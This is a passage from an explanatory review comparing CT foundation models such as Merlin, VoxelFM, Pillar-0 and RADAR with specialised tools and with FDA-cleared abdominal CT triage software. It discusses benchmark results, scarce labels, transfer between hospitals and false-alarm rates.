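Merlin did better than VoxelFM only on its own dataset, and the 0.013 lead could be due to chance (p = 0.067). Moreno-Aguado and colleagues suspect that Merlin benefited from training on Stanford's reports, since the labels for the 30 findings come from the same kind of report.

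But VoxelFM had advantages too. Most of these tasks involve the chest, and VoxelFM had trained on tens of thousands of chest CTs while Merlin had trained on none. VoxelFM also trained on the images, but not the reports, from the training parts of CT-RATE and the Merlin dataset. Its developers excluded the test parts of those two datasets, but did not mention doing so for TotalSegmentator, which supplied 1,092 scans for VoxelFM's training and 1,204 for the outlining task. VoxelFM may therefore have trained on some of the outlining task's test images, though without their outlines.

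The outlining result also depends on the setup. Merlin beat VoxelFM in Anirudh and Thiagarajan's test on 20 TotalSegmentator structures. The two teams used different decoders, image sizes and lists of structures, and together these differences reversed the ranking.

The Merlin team suggests that radiologists could use the model to find similar past cases, so the search for scans with the same abnormality is relevant here. Each search had one correct scan among 100, so guessing would put it in the top 10 in 10% of searches. Merlin put it there in 13.2%. Moreno-Aguado and colleagues think that the scanner, the patient's build and the part of the body shown can affect an embedding more than the disease does. They recommend searching reports by keyword instead. The test used only chest scans, so Merlin might do better on abdominal ones.

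Pillar-0, a general model trained on scans of several body regions, came closer to Merlin's performance. In the Egyptian study by Elbakry and colleagues, when both models could use all of a patient's scans, including those with injected dye, Merlin had the higher average AUROC at both centres (0.765 versus 0.738 at the first and 0.686 versus 0.667 at the second).

The better model varied by organ. At the second centre, Merlin scored higher on the liver (0.779 to 0.715) and spleen (0.746 to 0.621), while Pillar-0 scored higher on the pancreas (0.929 to 0.863) and kidneys (0.719 to 0.622). A hospital interested in one organ could therefore choose the wrong model if it looked only at the average.

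### When labels are scarce

Merlin outperformed nnU-Net when only 29 outlined scans were available, which suggests that general models help most when labels are scarce. *Pillar-0* (2025) adds evidence from brain haemorrhage detection, where its model reached an AUROC above 0.95 with a twentieth of the data that the next most efficient model needed.

Pillar-0 also beat Sybil, an established specialised tool that predicts a patient's future risk of lung cancer from a chest CT. Pillar-0's C-index was 3.0 points higher (on a scale of 100) on data from the US National Lung Screening Trial, 5.9 points higher at Massachusetts General Hospital and 1.9 points higher at Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. This is better evidence for general models than a win over a baseline network that the same team trained.

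However, a general model can need many labels too. Moreno-Aguado and colleagues trained classifiers to detect Covid-19. With 184 labelled scans, VoxelFM had an AUROC of 0.74 and Merlin only 0.54, which is close to guessing. With about 920, VoxelFM scored 0.81 and Merlin 0.76. Merlin's abdominal training probably gave it little useful information about infected lungs, so the classifier had to learn more from the labels.

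General models can also save experts the work of outlining tumours. *Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches* (2026) used embeddings from CT Foundation to predict whether head and neck cancer would spread to distant organs after radiation treatment. It compared them with radiomics, a method that calculates the shape, brightness and texture of an outlined tumour, and with a vision transformer trained from scratch. The embeddings did as well as or better than both, without anyone having to outline the tumour first.

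The transformer received only the area around the tumour, while CT Foundation processed much more of the scan and may have benefited from signs outside that area.

*Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography* (2026) argues that most comparisons of this kind are too narrow. They typically use one way of outlining the tumour, one classifier and one pair of hospitals, so a different choice might change which method performs best. The paper presents a broader test for datasets of around 100 patients, with five ways of extracting features, seven classifiers and three choices of outline. This gives 105 combinations for each of five medical tasks, not counting variants for 2D models.

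### Telling similar diseases apart

The liver tumour study by Yamagishi and colleagues tested whether models could identify the disease, which is harder than detecting that something is wrong with the liver. With linear probes, RADAR was right for 79.9% of patients and Merlin for 60.9%. Both did much worse without any training on the task.

RADAR gives a separate score to each of 146 findings. When the researchers took the highest of its four liver tumour scores as the diagnosis, the diagnosis was right 54.4% of the time. This method classified 129 of 421 cancers (31%) as haemangiomas, which are benign and usually need no treatment, so the mistake could delay cancer treatment.

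Merlin has no output for liver haemangiomas, so the researchers tested it only on the 421 patients with cancer, with three possible answers. It was right 45.6% of the time, while always answering "metastasis" would have been right 52% of the time. The researchers used Merlin's diagnosis-code outputs and didn't try written prompts.

A linear probe on the same scans raised RADAR's accuracy by 21.7 percentage points, so its embeddings contain useful information despite the poor results. The problem is that RADAR scores each diagnosis as a separate yes-or-no question, and the scores aren't comparable with one another. Suppose that liver cancers and haemangiomas both get a haemangioma score of about 0.7, while the cancer score is 0.6 for cancers and 0.2 for haemangiomas. The cancer score separates the two perfectly, but the haemangioma score is always the highest. A linear probe can learn to correct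 for this.

The best specialised model in the dataset's original publication, a radiomics model, was right 70.6% of the time, which places it between the RADAR and Merlin probes. This comparison should be treated with caution because the radiomics model received images cropped around outlined tumours, while RADAR and Merlin worked from the whole scan.

The probes may have relied on signs of a patient's sex or cirrhosis rather than on the tumour itself. All the patients with breast cancer metastases were women, and 66% of those with the most common kind of primary liver cancer had cirrhosis, compared with 1% of those with haemangiomas.

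The study's second dataset, from another hospital, showed that classifiers are hard to transfer. Yamagishi and colleagues first applied the classifiers unchanged, then adjusted their outputs using some of that hospital's scans.

| Method | Correct diagnoses | Cancers classified as benign, out of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR without a trained classifier | 72.0% | 8 |
| RADAR with the first hospital's classifier | 65.9% | 0 |
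| RADAR after local adjustment | 76.8% | 6 |
| Merlin with the first hospital's classifier | 32.9% | 4 |
| Merlin after local adjustment | 57.3% | 22 |

Local adjustment made both models more accurate overall but also more likely to classify a cancer as benign. After adjustment, Merlin classified almost half the cancers as benign. A hospital might reasonably prefer the unadjusted version of RADAR, which was less accurate overall but didn't miss any cancers.

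For some tasks, even a linear probe isn't enough. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) tested SuPreM, a pretrained CT network, on detecting abnormal kidneys. The best linear probe had an AUROC of 0.605, compared with 0.840 after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version also received outlines as input, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers concluded that much of what SuPreM had learned becomes useful only when its weights are fine-tuned.

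### The case for using both

The main argument for a general model is that it covers many tasks, since hospitals can't easily maintain 82 separate networks. But specialised tools are easier to check. A hospital can test a tool for one disease on a few hundred local scans and choose a cut-off that suits its patients. If the tool measures the width of the aorta, a radiologist can repeat the measurement. Checking each of a general model's hundreds of outputs this way would take far more work.

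Developers can also combine the two approaches. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Super-Generalist*, trained their model, SuG, in three stages. It first learned to outline organs and tumours, as a specialised tool would. It then learned to match each organ with the relevant part of the radiology report, and finally to connect descriptions of tumours with their location in the scan. The researchers compared it with other models on 54 abdominal diseases:

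| Model | Kind of training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | General | 0.719 |
| fVLM | General | 0.813 |
| ViSD-Boost | General | 0.849 |
| Earlier methods that the team adapted | General and specialised | 0.858 to 0.867 |
| SuG | General and specialised | 0.901 |

All the combined methods did better than the best general method. But they had learned from tumours that experts had outlined, so part of their lead may come from having more labelled data. Such outlines are expensive, and avoiding that expense is one of the main reasons for building a general model.

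HoloCT's developers tested the benefit of combining tasks more directly, by training versions of their model with and without each kind of data. Adding outlining data raised the F1 for detecting lesions from 0.256 to 0.351. Adding text to a version trained only on outlining raised its Dice score slightly, from 0.601 to 0.613. The finished model also detected lesions better when prompted for an outline as well as an answer, with an F1 of 0.562 compared with 0.505.

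Dahal and Lo suggest a simpler combination that uses measurements for findings such as aneurysms and a vision model for findings such as bowel obstruction. They haven't tested it yet, but their results for individual findings suggest it could beat either method alone.

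## How do Merlin's results compare with those of CT tools cleared for hospitals?

Abdominal CT tools with US regulatory clearance have much higher reported accuracy than Merlin, with an AUROC above 0.95 for most of the findings they cover. But each tool covers only a few urgent findings, and its developers tested it differently from Merlin. The Merlin paper does not compare Merlin with a commercial product, so the only evidence comes from separate tests on different scans.

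### What the FDA clears

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a product for a stated use, not an AI model in general. Under the usual procedure, called 510(k), a company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which doesn't have to examine the same part of the body. In November 2025, the FDA cleared software from the Boston company a2z Radiology AI that checks abdominal CTs for seven findings. The existing product used for comparison looks for bleeding on head CTs, according to Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage*, a copy of the FDA's public summary.

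Both products are triage software. They check scans as they arrive and send a notification when they detect a suspected urgent finding, so a radiologist can read that scan sooner. Under the regulation, triage software can't mark the suspicious area on the original image or remove scans from the queue. If the software misses a case, a radiologist still reads the scan in its normal turn. Triage is a much more limited task than making a diagnosis or writing a report.

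The software flags a finding when its score passes a fixed threshold. The company reports the sensitivity (share of cases caught) and specificity (share of unaffected patients not flagged) at that threshold. a2z had to show that both were above 80% for free air and small bowel obstruction, and that the AUROC was above 0.95 for each of the other five findings. The company runs these tests and the FDA reviews the results.

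Most medical AI that has passed this kind of review is for radiology. Blankemeier and colleagues cite a May 2024 count in which radiology accounted for 671 of 882 cleared machine learning devices (76%).

### What two cleared tools scored

Aidoc, an Israeli company, received clearance in January 2026 for a triage tool that covers 11 findings on body CTs. The FDA's summary (2026) describes a test on 1,769 scans from six US sites. Each finding had its own set of 280 scans, about half of them positive, and three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. The a2z test used 675 scans from 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan, and a third decided when they disagreed.

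These are some of the results at each tool's balanced setting:

| Tool | Finding | Positive scans / total | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc | Appendicitis | 141 / 280 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 0.995 |
| Aidoc | Small bowel obstruction | 154 / 280 | 95.5% | 96.0% | 0.974 |
| Aidoc | Kidney stone blocking urine flow | 150 / 280 | 94.0% | 96.9% | 0.986 |
| Aidoc | Spleen injury | 140 / 280 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 1.000 |
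| a2z | Small bowel obstruction | 99 / 675 | 88.9% | 98.1% | Not given |
| a2z | Free air | 112 / 675 | 89.3% | 88.6% | Not given |
| a2z | Aneurysm of the abdominal aorta | 76 / 675 | 97.4% | 97.5% | 0.995 |

Even the two tools are hard to compare with each other. For small bowel obstruction, Aidoc's tool has higher sensitivity and a2z's has higher specificity, partly because the companies set different thresholds. At a2z's most sensitive setting, sensitivity rises to 94.9% and specificity falls to 91.7%.

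### Why these figures can't be set beside Merlin's

F1 depends on how common a finding is in the test. In a2z's test for free air, the software correctly flagged about 100 of 112 positive scans and wrongly flagged about 64 of the 563 negative scans. That gives an F1 of 0.72, slightly below Merlin's average of 0.741 for its 30 findings. But Merlin's test had equal numbers of positive and negative scans, and with that mix, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a2z an F1 of 0.89.

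AUROC is a better basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on how many of the scans have the finding. In an outside test with written prompts on Stanford scans, Merlin's AUROC was 0.72 for appendicitis and 0.87 for bowel obstruction, far below Aidoc's scores. Only two of the 30 findings scored above 0.95, a surgically removed gallbladder and atherosclerosis, and neither is an emergency.

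Part of this gap could come from the labels. Merlin's labels came from radiology reports, while the companies had radiologists review the test scans. Label errors limit the score a model can reach. If 5% of the positive labels and 5% of the negative labels are wrong, even a perfect model has an AUROC of only 0.95. The choice of patients also matters, because obvious cases are easier to detect than early or mild disease.

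Still, differences between the tests probably can't explain a gap as large as the one for appendicitis. Aidoc trained its software on images labelled for each finding, while Merlin relied on written phrases. A fairer comparison would use a version of Merlin fine-tuned on labelled appendicitis cases, ideally tested on the same scans as the cleared tools.

Merlin's outside tests used 37,855 abdominal scans, many more than the companies' tests, but the cleared tools were tested on a wider mix of scanners. Aidoc's test included scanners from four manufacturers, each of which supplied at least 16% of the scans for every finding. In a2z's test, 69% of the scans had 5 mm slices, and the company reports no meaningful drop in accuracy for any slice thickness. Merlin's F1 fell to 0.647 at the outside hospital where nearly all the slices were thicker than 3 mm.

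The regulation also requires enough test cases to estimate accuracy for important groups of patients. A requirement like this would be hard to meet for many of Merlin's 692 phenotypes, because the minimum was 21 positive scans per phenotype. If a tool detected 20 of 21 cases, its sensitivity would be 95%, but the 95% confidence interval would start at about 76%.

### How many alarms are right?

A tool can meet the 80% goals even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. In a test of 500 patients with a condition and 500 without it, the tool raises 400 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 80% of its alarms are correct.

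If only 2% of 1,000 patients have the condition, the tool catches 16 of the 20 cases but also flags 196 of the 980 other patients. Only 16 of the 212 flagged patients, or under 8%, have the condition.

The next table compares this with Aidoc's appendicitis results at three of its settings, again for 1,000 patients of whom 20 have the condition.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
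|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% example | 80% | 80% | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| Aidoc, most sensitive | 99.3% | 88.5% | 20 | 113 | 15% |
| Aidoc, default | 97.9% | 97.8% | 20 | 22 | 48% |
| Aidoc, most specific | 96.5% | 100% | 19 | 0 | 100% |

The last row looks perfect because the tool made no false alarms on the 139 test scans without appendicitis. With so few scans, the true specificity could be as low as 97.4%, the lower end of the confidence interval. At that specificity, the tool would raise about 25 false alarms, and only 43% of its alarms would be correct.

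False alarms also add up when a tool checks for many findings at once. At Aidoc's default settings, the 11 specificities imply about 27 false alarms per 100 patients who have none of the conditions. The real number may be lower, because many of the test's negative scans showed other diseases. Aidoc says its tool produces roughly a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition products, but the FDA summary doesn't include that comparison.

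False alarms would be a much worse problem for Merlin. If it wrongly flags about 26% of negative scans for each finding, as its average F1 suggests, a scan with none of the 30 findings would produce about eight false alarms. Merlin would need better accuracy or much stricter thresholds to be useful for triage.

### Cleared CT tools built on foundation models

The FDA has cleared at least three CT tools built on a foundation model, all of them from Aidoc and all for triage:

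- A tool for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. It served as the comparison product for the other two.
- The tool for 11 findings, cleared in January 2026. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives a total of 14 cleared uses for the software, including earlier ones.
- A tool for four more findings, cleared in March 2026. They are a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a broken or dislocated shoulder.

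The March tool was tested in the same way as the January one. The FDA summary describes 280 scans per finding and 772 different scans in total, again from six US sites. Aidoc's goal was for the lower end of the AUROC confidence interval to be above 0.95.

These clearances show that software derived from a foundation model can reach high accuracy on several findings. But Aidoc fine-tuned the model on labelled images, then locked it so it no longer changes. The FDA cleared the finished software for the listed findings, and Aidoc can't add others just by writing new prompts.

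Both of Aidoc's 2026 tests were retrospective, meaning they used existing scans. They measured how accurate the software was on its own and how quickly it sent notifications, which took the January tool 45 seconds on average. They didn't measure whether radiologists made fewer mistakes or patients recovered more often.

Other recent clearances are less relevant to Merlin. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reports that a2z received clearance for ten more findings in September, including appendicitis and injuries to the liver, spleen and kidneys. Neither this article nor the summary of a2z's earlier tool describes the software as based on a foundation model. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a foundation-model tool that goes beyond triage by locating suspected abnormalities, but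 it works on chest X-rays, not CTs.

### Merlin's path to clinical use

Merlin had not yet been cleared when its study came out in March 2026. According to NIH, the researchers hope to use earlier clearances as precedents for simpler tasks, while refining Merlin for harder ones such as report writing. NIH doesn't specify the simpler tasks, but triage for one or a few urgent findings would be a natural choice, since the FDA has already cleared similar products.

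The Merlin paper's evidence is retrospective too. A prospective study would run the model on new patients as they are scanned, and a reader study would test whether radiologists work faster or more accurately with its help. The Aidoc and a2z clearances suggest that a triage product might not need either. Both kinds of study would matter more for the uses that Blankemeier and colleagues propose, such as drafting reports and pointing out missed findings, because those uses could directly change what a radiologist writes.

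The researchers also encourage users to fine-tune Merlin on their own data. That makes sense for research but is hard to reconcile with clearance of a locked product, because a hospital that retrained a cleared version would no longer be using the model the FDA had reviewed. The FDA can approve a plan for some changes in advance, as it did for a2z. Under that plan, the company can add training data or adjust the network, but it has to retest each new version, and the plan covers only the original seven findings.

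Besides the three authors who founded Cognita Imaging, four others have ties to Amazon or Google. According to the paper, Joseph Paul Cohen, Zaid Nabulsi, Diego Ardila and Wei-Hung Weng did the work separately from their positions at those companies. Google's CT Foundation was one of the models that Merlin outperformed, so the Google connection gives little reason to suspect bias in Merlin's favour.
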